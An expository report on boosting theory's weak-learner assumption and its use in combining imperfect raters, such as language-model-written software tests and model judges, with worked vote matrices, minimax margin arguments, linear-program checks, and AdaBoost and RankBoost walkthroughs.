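# The weak-learner assumption and the average-rater condition for combining imperfect raters

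## Raters, votes and what counts as beating chance

Combining imperfect raters means turning many fallible yes-or-no judgements about the same items into one reliable verdict. The raters may be jurors, classifiers, medical tests, software tests or language models acting as judges. Robert Schapire and Yoav Freund's boosting theory guarantees a reliable combination under the weak-learner assumption, which is that some rater beats chance however the items are weighted. Jury theorems, and recent work on software tests written by language models, require the raters to beat chance only on average, but also require their errors to be independent. "Beating chance" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the same rater can meet one and fail another.

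As a running example, suppose a language model has written about 200 candidate programs for one problem and about 500 tests to check them, and someone must pick a program. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing at roughly this scale. Having one model write both the programs and the tests, and choosing by how well they agree, goes back at least to *CodeT* (2022). Some of the tests are wrong, but finding out which ones requires running them on a program known to be correct, and nobody has one yet.

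Better models have reduced this problem but not eliminated it. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave six coding agents written specifications of 165 open-source applications and had them write tests without seeing the code. On average, 88% of the tests were valid, meaning the real application passed them. The figure was 96.1% for Claude Opus 5, 94.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 74.1% for the weakest agent. But a valid test may still catch very few faults. *TestSuiteBench* also included faulty versions of each application, 74 on average, and even Opus 5's valid tests caught only 55.5% of them.

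### The vote matrix

A rater is anything that gives a yes-or-no vote, and an item is whatever it votes on. Here the tests are the raters, the programs are the items, and a pass is a yes. The pool is the fixed set of m raters on hand. Running all m tests on all n programs fills the vote matrix, a table with one row per item and one column per rater, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. (For tests it also goes by the name of pass matrix.) Here is a small invented one, with five tests and six programs:

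| Program | True status | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D | incorrect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| E | incorrect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| F | incorrect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whoever chooses a program sees the ones and zeros but not the column of true statuses. Majority vote, the simplest rule, gives every rater the same weight, so it amounts to counting passes. Here the faulty program E ties with A and C at four passes, so a random pick among the three leaders is wrong one time in three.

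The alternative is to weight the raters unequally. Each rater gets a non-negative weight, the weights sum to one, and an item's score is the total weight of the raters that voted yes on it. If T4 gets zero weight and the other four tests get 0.25 each, A and C score 1, B and E score 0.75, D scores 0.5 and F scores 0.25. The two top-scoring programs are now both correct. This fixes only the ranking, since a rule that accepts every program scoring above one half would still accept E.

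Combining votes helps to the extent that the votes provide separate evidence. The usual formal version of this condition is conditional independence, which means that, given an item's true status, one rater's vote carries no information about another's. The probability of any pattern of votes among the correct programs is then the product of the raters' separate probabilities, and the same holds among the incorrect ones.

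Votes that are conditionally independent given the truth can still be correlated overall. Suppose half the programs are correct, and each of two tests passes 90% of the correct programs and 30% of the incorrect ones, so that each passes 60% of all programs. Under conditional independence, 81% of the correct programs and 9% of the incorrect ones pass both tests, which is 45% of all programs. If the tests were independent overall, only 36% would pass both. The extra 9 percentage points are harmless because they come from both tests tracking whether a program is correct. But if both tests miss the same kinds of errors, the same 30% of incorrect programs may pass both, and the second test then catches none of the incorrect programs that the first one missed.

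Sun and colleagues treat conditional independence as a standard assumption when programs and tests are independent samples from a language model. But sampling tests separately does not make them fully conditionally independent. Incorrect programs have different bugs, and two tests that both try an empty list will tend to fail the same incorrect programs, even if the model wrote the tests separately.

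### Accuracy, discriminative power and edge

The most familiar measure of a rater is accuracy, the share of items on which its vote matches the true status. A rater beats chance on this measure if it scores above one half.

A rater's discriminative power, δ = α − β, is its yes-rate on good items (α) minus its yes-rate on bad items (β). A rater is informative if δ is positive, uninformative if δ is zero and misleading if δ is negative. Sun and colleagues also interpret δ using random pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. A test scores +1 if only the correct program passes, −1 if only the incorrect one passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail, and δ is the test's average score. In the table above, δ is 2/3 for T2 and T5, 1/3 for T3, 0 for T1 and −2/3 for T4.

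A rater's edge is defined only relative to a weighting of the items, which is a set of non-negative numbers, summing to one, that fix how much each item counts. The rater's error rate is the total weight of the items it gets wrong, and its edge is one half minus that error rate. For example, T2 is wrong only about program D. With equal weights on the six programs, its error rate is 1/6 and its edge is 1/3. If D instead gets half of the weight and the other five programs share the rest, the same votes give T2 an error rate of 1/2 and an edge of zero.

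These measures are more closely related than they look. A standard way to grade a ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random good item scores above a random bad one, counting ties as half. A single yes-or-no rater puts the good item strictly above the bad one when it votes yes on the good one and no on the bad one, which has probability α(1 − β). It produces a tie when it gives both the same vote, with probability αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β). So

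AUC = α(1 − β) + ½[αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)] = ½ + ½(α − β) = ½ + δ/2.

An AUC above one half is thus the same condition as a positive δ. The choice between accuracy and δ is a choice of how to weight the items. The edge is δ/2 when the good items together carry half the total weight and the bad items carry the other half, and it is accuracy minus one half when every item counts equally.

The same connection holds in the ranking version of boosting, which works with pairs of items. In *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences*, Freund, Iyer and colleagues (2003) weight pairs in which one item should rank above the other, and measure a rater by its weighted average vote on those pairs. If all good–bad pairs have equal weight, a yes-or-no rater's average is exactly δ. The algorithm moves weight toward the pairs that remain hardest to order, so a rater's measured quality changes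 as the weights change.

### Where the measures disagree

Let π be the share of items that are good. Accuracy equals πα + (1 − π)(1 − β), so it depends on π, and δ does not. That is enough to make them disagree badly:

| Test | α | β | Share of programs correct | Accuracy | δ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every program passes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Strict | 0.40 | 0.05 | 90% | 45.5% | 0.35 | 0.675 |
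| Strict, on a balanced set | 0.40 | 0.05 | 50% | 67.5% | 0.35 | 0.675 |
| Lenient and misleading | 0.90 | 0.95 | 90% | 81.5% | −0.05 | 0.475 |

The test that every program passes is right about 80% of programs because 80% of them are correct. It adds one pass to every program's total, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. The strict test is less accurate than a coin flip, but out of 1,000 programs, 900 of them correct, it passes 360 correct ones and 5 incorrect ones. A program that passes is therefore correct with probability 98.6%, up from 90% before the test. The test's accuracy is low because it rejects the other 540 correct programs, and it would have been above one half if fewer than about 82% of the programs had been correct. The last test is right about 81.5% of programs, even though it is more likely to pass an incorrect program than a correct one.

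On a balanced set of items, the two measures agree on whether a rater beats chance, because accuracy is then exactly ½ + δ/2. They also agree for any rater that votes yes on more than half of the good items and fewer than half of the bad ones. Such a rater beats chance by both measures, whatever the share of good items. The measures can conflict when a rater votes yes on most good items and most bad items, or no on most of both, and tests very often do this.

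The same is true of model judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 8.3% violated a safety policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B has higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but Judge A has higher δ (which the paper calls by its older name from medical diagnosis, Youden's J), 0.61 against 0.49. The aim was to compare how often different models misbehave. If two models' true rates differ by ten percentage points, a judge with δ = 0.61 will on average report a difference of 6.1 points. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, picking by balanced accuracy, which is (1 + δ)/2, found the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy.

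Accuracy at the actual share of good items is the right measure when someone must act on one rater's verdict for each item and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. For ranking items, δ is the better guide, because a rater's general tendency to say yes or no raises or lowers all the scores together.

A misleading rater can also be useful if someone knows it is misleading. Collot and colleagues point out that flipping its output corrects it, and the boosting algorithm of Freund and colleagues can do the equivalent by giving it a negative weight. If weights must be non-negative, the best option is to ignore the rater.

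### Why a wrong test can still be informative

Whether a test with a wrong expected output is misleading depends on how the output is wrong. If the problem has a single right answer and the test requires a different one, every correct program fails, so α = 0 and δ = −β. Then δ is negative if any incorrect program gives the required answer, and zero otherwise. T4 in the small matrix is a test of this kind.

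Many problems allow more than one right answer. Suppose a function should return any two numbers in a list that add up to a target, but a test accepts only the pair that comes first. The test misstates the task, because it rejects programs that do what the task asks. If 60% of the correct programs and 10% of the incorrect ones return that pair, then δ = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the test is much more useful than a correct test that every program passes. Sun and colleagues give an example with eight programs and ten tests, nine of which reject at least one correct program. Seven of those nine still have a positive δ, so a filter that kept only correct tests would discard most of the evidence.

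Overly strict tests are common in practice. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 software-repair tasks from a widely used benchmark, in which 35.5% of the tasks had tests that enforce unstated implementation details. The auditors chose tasks that a model often failed, so the rate in the full benchmark is probably lower. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so valid solutions that don't use the name fail. Such a test is informative only if correct programs use the name more often than incorrect ones. They may or may not, especially since OpenAI found models that remembered details of the original fixes from their training.

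Overly strict tests lower α, while tests that check too little raise β. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the successor benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found both faults, including tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

Sun and colleagues' data show that 18.8% of the tests generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, were misleading on one set of programming problems and 26.3% on another, excluding tests that every program or no program passed. Uninformative tests seem to be more common than misleading ones. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *R2E-Gym* that, on most problems, fewer than 20% of generated tests could distinguish top-ranked correct code changes from top-ranked incorrect ones. "Toxic" tests, which pass an incorrect change and fail a correct one, were rare overall but reached 10% on some problems.

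A model can produce such tests when it sees faulty code while writing them. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) counts a test as misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the repaired one, because it asserts the bug as the intended behaviour. The test's vote on that pair of programs is −1, but its δ is an average over all pairs and could still be positive.

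A useful test can have a low δ. In the benchmark of Egashira and colleagues, a typical application has 679 reference tests, and 73% of the faulty versions fail exactly one of them. Against these faults, almost every reference test has a δ barely above zero, yet together the tests catch every fault, because one failure is enough to reject a program. This rule depends on all the tests being valid. When some are wrong, their votes can easily outweigh the single vote that separates a correct program from a nearly correct one.

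### What to settle about a pool

Any guarantee about combined votes rests on some version of the assumption that the raters beat chance, and the versions differ in which raters must do so. In the small matrix, not every test is informative, but at least one is, and the tests are informative on average because the mean δ is 0.2. Sun and colleagues describe the classical weak-learner condition as requiring every ranker to be better than random. In boosting theory, however, the condition is that for every weighting, at least one rater has an edge.

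Whether a condition concerns one weighting of the items or all of them matters just as much. T2 and T5 both have an edge of 1/3 when all items have equal weight, but no test in the pool has a positive edge when programs D and E each carry half of the weight.

α, β, δ and the edge are simple to calculate if the true statuses are known. Otherwise, the votes don't determine even the sign of δ without some further assumption, because swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" throughout changes the sign of every δ but leaves the vote matrix unchanged.

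The last question is whether the raters' errors are independent given the true status. The votes alone can mislead here too, because two tests that agree unusually often may both be correct or may be making the same mistakes.

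## What the weak-learner assumption requires of a pool of raters

The weak-learner assumption comes from a question about learning algorithms. In the late 1980s, Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that several kinds of rule are too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, unless some well-known codes are easy to break. They also introduced weak learning, a more modest goal in which the algorithm only has to find a rule slightly more accurate than a coin flip. They left open whether every problem that allows weak learning also allows learning to any desired accuracy.

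The obvious approach, running the weak algorithm many times and taking a majority vote, can fail. *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting* (Kearns, 1988) gives a small example. Its algorithm starts with a rule that accepts only items with all five listed features. Whenever it meets a good item that lacks one of them, it drops that feature from the rule, and it stops once the rule accepts noticeably more than half of the good items. Only the first feature actually matters. But 1% of the good items lack the fifth feature, and at least 99% of runs never drop it, so the majority rejects those items however many runs there are.

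Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that weak learning is enough, provided the weights of the items change between runs. His construction first runs the algorithm on the original weights. It then reweights the items so that those the first rule gets right and those it gets wrong each carry half the total, which cuts the first rule's edge to zero, and runs the algorithm again. A third run uses only the items on which the first two rules disagree. If each rule has an error rate of at most a on its own weighting, the majority of the three has an error rate of at most 3a² − 2a³ on the original one. An error rate of 40% falls to 35.2%, and nesting the construction five levels deep brings it below 3%. The same formula gives the error rate of a majority vote among three raters that each err independently with probability a, so reweighting achieves the bound that a jury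 theorem gets by assuming independence.

Freund and Schapire (1995) introduced AdaBoost, a later and more practical form of boosting, in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. It requires no advance knowledge of how much better than chance the weak rules are.

### The definition, in order

*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) defines a γ-weak learner, for a fixed γ > 0, as an algorithm that, for every weighting of the items, returns a hypothesis whose error rate under that weighting is at most ½ − γ. A hypothesis is a rule that votes yes or no on each item, so it is a rater. Schapire's original definition was a little looser because it allowed the algorithm to fail with small probability and its advantage over chance to shrink, though not too fast, as the problem grew.

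For a fixed pool, the assumption requires that for every weighting of the n items, some rater in the pool has an edge of at least γ. The rater can differ from one weighting to another. A single rater with an edge under every weighting would have to be perfect, because all the weight could go on one item that the rater gets wrong.

A learner can produce new raters as it goes. For instance, a program that fits decision trees fits a new tree to whatever weights it receives, without needing a list of possible trees. With a fixed pool of m raters, the learner only computes each rater's error rate under the current weights and returns the rater with the lowest. There are only 2ⁿ ways to vote on n items, so even a tree-fitting program is in effect searching a finite pool, though perhaps a very large one.

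The weak-learner assumption fails for a fixed pool of raters if, under some weighting, no rater has an edge. Further reweighting is then useless, and the pool needs a new rater. Asking a language model for another test, aimed at the programs that the existing tests get wrong, uses the model as a learner, but the new test is not guaranteed to have an edge.

### Not every rater, and not only the original items

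Sun and colleagues use the common paraphrase that every rater must beat chance. It probably comes from descriptions of boosting, where each hypothesis the learner returns must beat chance under the weights of its own round. This requirement applies only to the raters the algorithm picks, so the pool may also contain any number of raters that don't meet it.

Adding raters to a pool cannot break the assumption, because the best available edge under each weighting of the items either stays the same or goes up. If a pool satisfies the assumption with some γ, it still satisfies it with the same γ after someone adds a thousand raters that are wrong about every item, although the average rater is now very inaccurate.

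It is also not enough for every rater to beat chance on the original items. In the small matrix of five tests and six programs, T2 errs only on program D and T5 errs only on program E, but neither beats chance when D and E carry half the weight each. A pool of just these two raters therefore fails the assumption.

Kearns described a more extreme case, in which telling good items from bad is as hard as a problem on which cryptographers rely, except for two special items that anyone can classify. One special item always carries 1% of the weight of the good items, and the other 1% of the weight of the bad ones. A learner that gets the special items right and flips a coin on the rest is right 50.5% of the time, so it beats chance under these weights. If the cryptographers are right that their problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can do appreciably better. Kearns concluded that any proof that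 weak learning suffices must use success under every weighting, not only the one of interest.

### Why the assumption is equivalent to a margin

Let Mᵢⱼ be +1 if rater j is right about item i and −1 if it is wrong. Filling in this table requires comparing each vote in the vote matrix with the item's true status, so the table exists only for items whose true status someone knows.

If the items have weights dᵢ and rater j has error rate ε under these weights, the weighted average of column j is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε, which is twice the rater's edge. If the raters have weights wⱼ instead, the weighted average of row i is the weight of the raters who are right minus the weight of those who are wrong. This is the margin on item i, and the weighted vote gets the item right when the margin is positive.

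These two kinds of average belong to one game. One player picks an item and the other picks a rater. The second player wins a point if the rater is right about the item and loses a point if it is wrong. Both may randomise, the item player with probabilities d and the rater player with probabilities w. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in such a game it makes no difference who has to announce a strategy first:

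min over d of max over j of Σᵢ dᵢMᵢⱼ = max over w of min over i of Σⱼ wⱼMᵢⱼ.

Both sides equal a common value, v. The left side is twice the best rater's edge under the least favourable weighting of the items. The right side is the smallest margin on any item under the best weighted vote. So the assumption holds with edge γ exactly when some weighted vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every item, and the largest such γ is v/2.

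Suppose a weighted vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every item. Then its average margin is also at least 2γ under any weighting of the items. That average is a weighted mean of twice the raters' edges, and a mean cannot exceed its largest term, so some rater has an edge of at least γ. Von Neumann's theorem gives the converse, that if every weighting of the items leaves some rater with an edge of at least γ, then a single set of weights on the raters gives a margin of at least 2γ on every item.

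Freund and Schapire used this argument in 1996 to show that, under the weak-learner assumption, a weighted majority of the available hypotheses gets every item right. *On the equivalence of weak learnability and linear separability* (Shalev-Shwartz and Singer, 2010) states the exact match between edge and margin as a theorem, gives a different proof, and credits earlier work. Conventions for the edge differ by a factor of two, which makes bounds easy to misread. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer define the edge as 1 − 2ε, as does Hsu in *Boosting* (2020), who writes it as θ. Kakade's lecture notes, *Boosting*, use this report's convention, with edge γ and margin 2γ.

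A pool of raters meets the weak-learner assumption only if some weighted vote of the raters is right about every item. This is more than the assumption seems to require, which is that raters be slightly better than a coin. Kakade remarks that the assumption is "considerably stronger than what one might initially think".

### Three items, three raters

The smallest interesting case has three raters, each wrong about a different item:

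| Item | R1 | R2 | R3 | Margin with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1/3 |

Suppose three raters judge three items, and each rater is wrong about a different item. Under any weighting of the items, at least one item carries a third of the weight or less. The rater that is wrong about that item has an error rate of at most 1/3, and so an edge of at least 1/6. When the items are weighted equally, every rater has an edge of exactly 1/6, so γ cannot be larger. A majority vote is right by two votes to one on every item, which is a margin of 1/3. The value of the game is therefore 1/3, twice the γ of 1/6, as the equivalence requires.

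No rater here is more than 67% accurate when the items are weighted equally, but the majority vote is right on every item. This depends entirely on which items each rater gets wrong. If all three raters were wrong about item 1 instead, their accuracies would be the same, but their best worst-case margin would be −1. Removing R3 from the original pool also breaks the weak-learner assumption, because neither R1 nor R2 has an edge when half the weight is on item 1 and half on item 2.

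### Checking a pool with a linear program

For a pool with known answers, a linear program finds v. The unknowns are the m rater weights and v itself:

maximise v, subject to Σⱼ wⱼMᵢⱼ ≥ v for every item i, Σⱼ wⱼ = 1, and every wⱼ ≥ 0.

If v is positive, the pool satisfies the assumption with γ = v/2, and a vote weighted by w gets every item right. If v is zero or negative, the pool does not satisfy the assumption. Hsu points out that this method works whenever one can list all the hypotheses, and boosting exists largely for cases where one can't. A table of 200 programs and 500 tests gives 501 unknowns and 200 margin constraints, which is a small problem for a modern solver.

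Every linear program has a dual, and solvers usually return its solution along with the main one. The dual of this program finds the least favourable weighting of the items:

minimise u, subject to Σᵢ dᵢMᵢⱼ ≤ u for every rater j, Σᵢ dᵢ = 1, and every dᵢ ≥ 0.

The smallest u equals v. When the pool fails the weak-learner assumption, the weights d prove it, because no rater beats chance under them. Anyone can check this by computing m error rates.

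On the small matrix, v = 0. One best vote puts half its weight on T2 and half on T5, which gives margins of 1 on A, B, C and F and 0 on D and E. The dual puts half its weight on D and half on E. T2 is right about E, and T3 and T5 are right about D, but every test that is right about one of these programs is wrong about the other, so no test does better than chance on the two together.

The dual solution therefore describes the rater that the pool lacks. A new rater can raise v only if its edge under d is greater than v/2. Suppose a sixth test, T6, rejects D, E and F and passes B and C, but wrongly rejects the correct program A. Its edge under d is ½, the largest possible. Solving the linear program again with T6 included gives a third of the weight to each of T2, T5 and T6, with margins of 1/3 on A, D and E and 1 on the other three programs. These three tests are each wrong about a different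 program, as in the example above, and γ is again 1/6, so T6 repairs the pool even though it rejects a correct program. The dual weights now fall equally on A, D and E, where the next new test would have to do well.

Since the check requires true statuses, it suits raters that will go on to judge other items, such as model judges being tested on questions with known answers. A positive v on a few items is weak evidence about the rest. If 500 tests pass or fail six programs by coin flip, the probability is above 99.9% that at least one test will be right about all six, and the linear program will then report v = 1, the highest possible value. The number of items must be large relative to the number of raters that could look good by luck, and the simplest safeguard is a second set of items kept out of the linear program.

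### One contradiction is enough to break it

The assumption holds exactly when some weighted vote of the raters is right on every item, so a single bad pair of items can make it fail. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer consider a data set with a large margin on every item except two, which look identical to every rater but have opposite statuses. Any rater that is right about one is wrong about the other, so putting half the weight on each gives every rater an edge of zero.

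For software tests, this happens when an incorrect program passes and fails the same tests as a correct one. Such cases need not be rare. In the test benchmark of Egashira and colleagues, most of a typical application's faulty versions fail just one reference test. Without that test, such a version passes every remaining test, as the correct application does. An error in the "known" answers can cause the same problem as a missing test if it gives two identical programs different labels.

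Shalev-Shwartz and Singer analyse and generalise a remedy proposed earlier by Servedio, Warmuth and others, which limits the weight on any one item to 1/k, for some whole number k. The limit prevents the dual from putting all its weight on a couple of hopeless items. The value of the game becomes the best achievable average of the k smallest margins, instead of the best achievable smallest margin. If this average is positive, at most k − 1 items can have margins below it. Setting k = 1 restores the original assumption, while setting k to n, the number of items, allows only equal weights and makes the most accurate single rater the best combination.

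In the small matrix with its original five tests, k = 3 is enough. The vote that splits its weight between T2 and T5 has three smallest margins of 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3. No weighting with at most a third on each program can bring T2 below 1/3, so the value is 1/3. This guarantees that at least four of the six programs have a margin of 1/3 or more, and A, B, C and F do.

Tolerating a few mislabelled items can weaken the guarantee considerably. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer show that if all but ν of the n items allow a margin of g, k should be at least 2ν(g + 1)/g to secure a margin of g/2 on at least n − k items. With 1,000 items, 5 of them mislabelled, and g = 0.2, k is 60, so the guarantee leaves out up to 60 items and halves the margin on the rest to 0.1.

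### Raters with negative weight

So far, we could only ignore a misleading rater. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer's definition uses the absolute value of the edge, so a rater that is reliably wrong counts as much as one that is reliably right. Kakade gets the same effect by assuming that the pool contains every rater's exact opposite. In the linear program, this means adding a copy of every column with its signs reversed. The value v then can't be negative, because putting equal weights on a rater and its opposite gives a margin of zero.

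Under this rule, the small matrix meets the assumption, which it failed when weights had to be non-negative. T4 is wrong about every program except F, so its opposite is right about every program except F. The best vote gives a quarter of the weight to each of T2, T5 and the opposites of T1 and T4. Three of these four are right about each program, so the margin is ½ everywhere and γ = ¼.

T1 helps even though every program passes it and its δ is zero, because its opposite is a constant "no" vote that makes acceptance harder. With a third of the weight on each of T2, T5 and "no", a program must pass both tests to be accepted. That rule classifies all six programs correctly, with a margin of 1/3 on the closest ones, without using a misleading test. Anyone checking a pool of tests should add a constant "yes" and a constant "no" to it. Otherwise the pool may fail the check only because one half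 is the wrong threshold for acceptance.

Ranking does not need a threshold. In the ranking version of boosting, each item is a pair of one correct and one incorrect program. Equal weights on T2 and T5 score every correct program at least half a point above every incorrect one, so the original pool satisfies the weak-learner assumption for pairs, although it does not satisfy it for single programs.

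Flipping a rater is risky when there are only a few items to judge it on, because the rater may look misleading by accident, and the flipped columns double the number of chances for a lucky fit. Some pools also fail the assumption even with flipped raters and constants included. Suppose an item is good when exactly one of two raters votes yes, and the four possible pairs of votes are equally common. The votes then determine every item's status. Yet each rater is right half the time, as are its opposite and both constants, so v = 0. The assumption fails because it concerns weighted sums of votes, and here the useful information is whether the two votes differ.

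### More than two possible answers

Mukherjee and Schapire (2011) observe in *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting* that, with yes-or-no votes, the assumption is the weakest condition under which boosting can work. The natural extension to three or more possible answers requires that, under every weighting of the items, some rater in the pool beats a random guess, but this is too weak. Their counterexample has three possible answers and two items, a and b, whose correct answers are 1 and 2. One rater always answers 1, and the other always answers 2. A random guess is wrong two times in three. Under any weighting of a and b, one of the two raters is wrong at most half the time, so the pool always contains a rater that beats guessing by at least 1/6. But both items receive identical votes, so no way of combining the votes can tell a from b.

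Requiring more than 50% accuracy under every weighting is sufficient, but it excludes many simple classifiers that would combine well. Mukherjee and Schapire show that the exact condition puts the weights on pairs of an item and one particular wrong answer to it. A rater scores +1 on a pair if it gives the correct answer, −1 if it gives that wrong answer and 0 if it gives any other answer. For every weighting of the pairs, some rater must have an average score of at least a fixed positive number. The two constant raters, one always answering 1 and the other always answering 2, fail this condition. With half the weight on "a, mistaken for 2" and half on "b, mistaken for 1", each scores +1 on one pair and −1 on the other, for an average of 0. A panel of judges choosing among several answers therefore has to separate the correct answer from each wrong one, which accuracy above the guessing rate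 does not guarantee.

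## Combining raters by boosting when correct answers are known

When the correct answer for every item is known, a linear program finds the best weights for a fixed pool of raters in one step. AdaBoost builds the weighted vote one rater at a time, so it also works when a learner keeps producing new raters. The number of rounds it can take has an upper limit.

### AdaBoost step by step

Schapire (1999), in *A Brief Introduction to Boosting*, gives the algorithm in a form that comes to this for a fixed pool:

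1. Give each of the n items a weight of 1/n.
2. Pick the rater with the lowest error rate ε under the current item weights.
3. Give that rater a weight of w = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weight of each item it got wrong by eʷ and the weight of each item it got right by e⁻ʷ, then rescale the item weights so that they sum to one.
5. Go back to step 2. After T rounds, take a vote in which each rater has the total weight it received.

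A rater with an error rate ε of one half gets zero weight, and the weight grows without limit as ε approaches zero. After step 4, the items that the rater got wrong carry exactly half the total weight. The same rater would therefore do no better than chance in the next round, so the algorithm has to find one that does better on those items.

The pool of three raters, each wrong about a different one of three items, shows the whole process. Ties go to the lowest-numbered rater.

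| Round | Weights of items 1, 2, 3 | Rater picked | ε | Rater's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | R1 | 1/3 | ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | R2 | 1/4 | ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | R3 | 1/6 | ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.80 |

After one round the vote is just R1, which is wrong about item 1. After two rounds R2 outvotes R1, so the vote is wrong about item 2. After three rounds R3 has the largest weight, 0.80, but R1 and R2 together have 0.90. Any two raters can therefore outvote the third, and the vote is right about all three items.

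### Why the errors disappear

Freund and Schapire proved that the share of items the vote gets wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof is short. Let Mᵢₜ be +1 if the rater picked in round t is right about item i and −1 if it is wrong, and let Fᵢ = Σₜ wₜMᵢₜ. The vote gets item i wrong only if Fᵢ ≤ 0, and in that case exp(−Fᵢ) is at least 1. So the share of items it gets wrong is at most

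(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−Fᵢ).

Let Zₜ be the sum of the item weights in round t after the multiplication in step 4 but before the rescaling. Item i starts with weight 1/n, and each round multiplies its weight by exp(−wₜMᵢₜ) and divides it by Zₜ, so after T rounds its weight is exp(−Fᵢ)/(n·Z₁Z₂…Z_T). These weights sum to one, so the bound above equals the product Z₁Z₂…Z_T.

It remains to make each Zₜ small. The items that the rater gets right have total weight 1 − ε, and the others have total weight ε, so

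Zₜ = (1 − ε)e⁻ʷ + εeʷ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), the formula in step 3. With this w, Zₜ = 2√(ε(1 − ε)). If the rater's edge is γₜ, so that ε = ½ − γₜ, then Zₜ equals √(1 − 4γₜ²), which is at most exp(−2γₜ²) because 1 − x ≤ e⁻ˣ. Under the weak-learner assumption, every γₜ is at least γ, so the share of wrong items after T rounds is at most exp(−2γ²T).

An error share below 1/n means no errors, so ln(n)/(2γ²) rounds, rounded up, are enough. For three items and γ = 1/6 that is 18 ln 3 ≈ 19.8, or 20 rounds, but the algorithm needed only three. The bound is loose partly because it treats every edge as 1/6, when the second and third raters had edges of 1/4 and 1/3. Even with the actual error rates, the product of the Zₜ is 0.61 after three rounds and first falls below 1/3 after six. The rest of the gap comes from bounding the number of errors by a sum of exponentials,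 which are positive even for items that the vote gets right.

The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of items. If γ = 0.1, the guarantee requires 265 rounds for 200 items and 461 for 10,000. Halving γ quadruples both figures.

Continuing after the last error disappears can raise the smallest margin. In the example, the margins after three rounds are 0.59, 0.35 and 0.05. As the rounds continue, the algorithm picks the three raters in turn with error rates that settle near 0.19, so their total weights even out. The smallest margin rises to 0.21 after six rounds and approaches 1/3, the best possible. However, Rudin and Schapire (2009), in *Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost*, cite an earlier proof that AdaBoost can converge to a smallest margin below the largest one available. For a fixed pool small enough to list, the linear program avoids this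 problem.

### RankBoost and pairs of items

On the small matrix of five tests and six programs, AdaBoost stalls if it isn't allowed to flip raters. It alternates between T2 and T5, and its error rates in the first five rounds are 0.17, 0.10, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.38, approaching one half. The vote always gets either program D or program E wrong. Error rates that climb towards one half are the usual sign that a pool does not meet the weak-learner assumption. The same five tests are still good enough for ranking, which needs no threshold.

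RankBoost, the ranking version of boosting by Freund and colleagues, puts its weights on pairs of one good item g and one bad item b. Let h be 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. A rater's quality in a given round is

r = Σ d(g, b)·[h(g) − h(b)],

where d(g, b) is the current weight of the pair and the sum runs over all pairs. The rater gets a weight of ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). The algorithm then lowers the weight of each pair that the rater ordered correctly, raises the weight of each pair that it reversed, and rescales. The proof above carries over with pairs in place of items. Each round multiplies the bound on the share of misordered pairs, with ties counted as misordered, by at most √(1 − r²). These are AdaBoost's formulas with r in place of 2γₜ.

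In the first round all pairs have equal weight, which is the case where r equals δ. With G good items and B bad ones, each pair weighs 1/(GB), and the sum splits in two:

r = (1/G) Σ h(g) − (1/B) Σ h(b) = α − β = δ.

So RankBoost starts by looking for the test with the largest discriminative power. In later rounds some items count for more than others, but r is still a difference between two yes-rates, because the weight of a pair is always the product of a weight for its good item and a weight for its bad one. Freund and colleagues use the same fact to save memory. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs, the algorithm stores 200 weights instead of 10,000.

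On the small matrix, T2 has r = 2/3 and gets a weight of 0.80. It ranks every correct program above E and F but ties them with D, so after reweighting, the three pairs that include D have 53% of the total pair weight. T5 rejects D and F, so with the new pair weights it has r = 0.76 and gets a weight of 1.01. After these two rounds, A, B and C score 1.81, E scores 1.01, D scores 0.80 and F scores 0, so every correct program ranks above every incorrect one.

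The misleading test T4 starts with r = −2/3, so RankBoost would give it a weight of −0.80. T4 was as good a first choice as T2, because the algorithm selects the test with the largest absolute value of r. Freund and colleagues also built a version that keeps each rater's total weight positive, partly to limit overfitting. If the raters are different cut-offs on a single score, mixing positive and negative weights can produce almost any function of that score.

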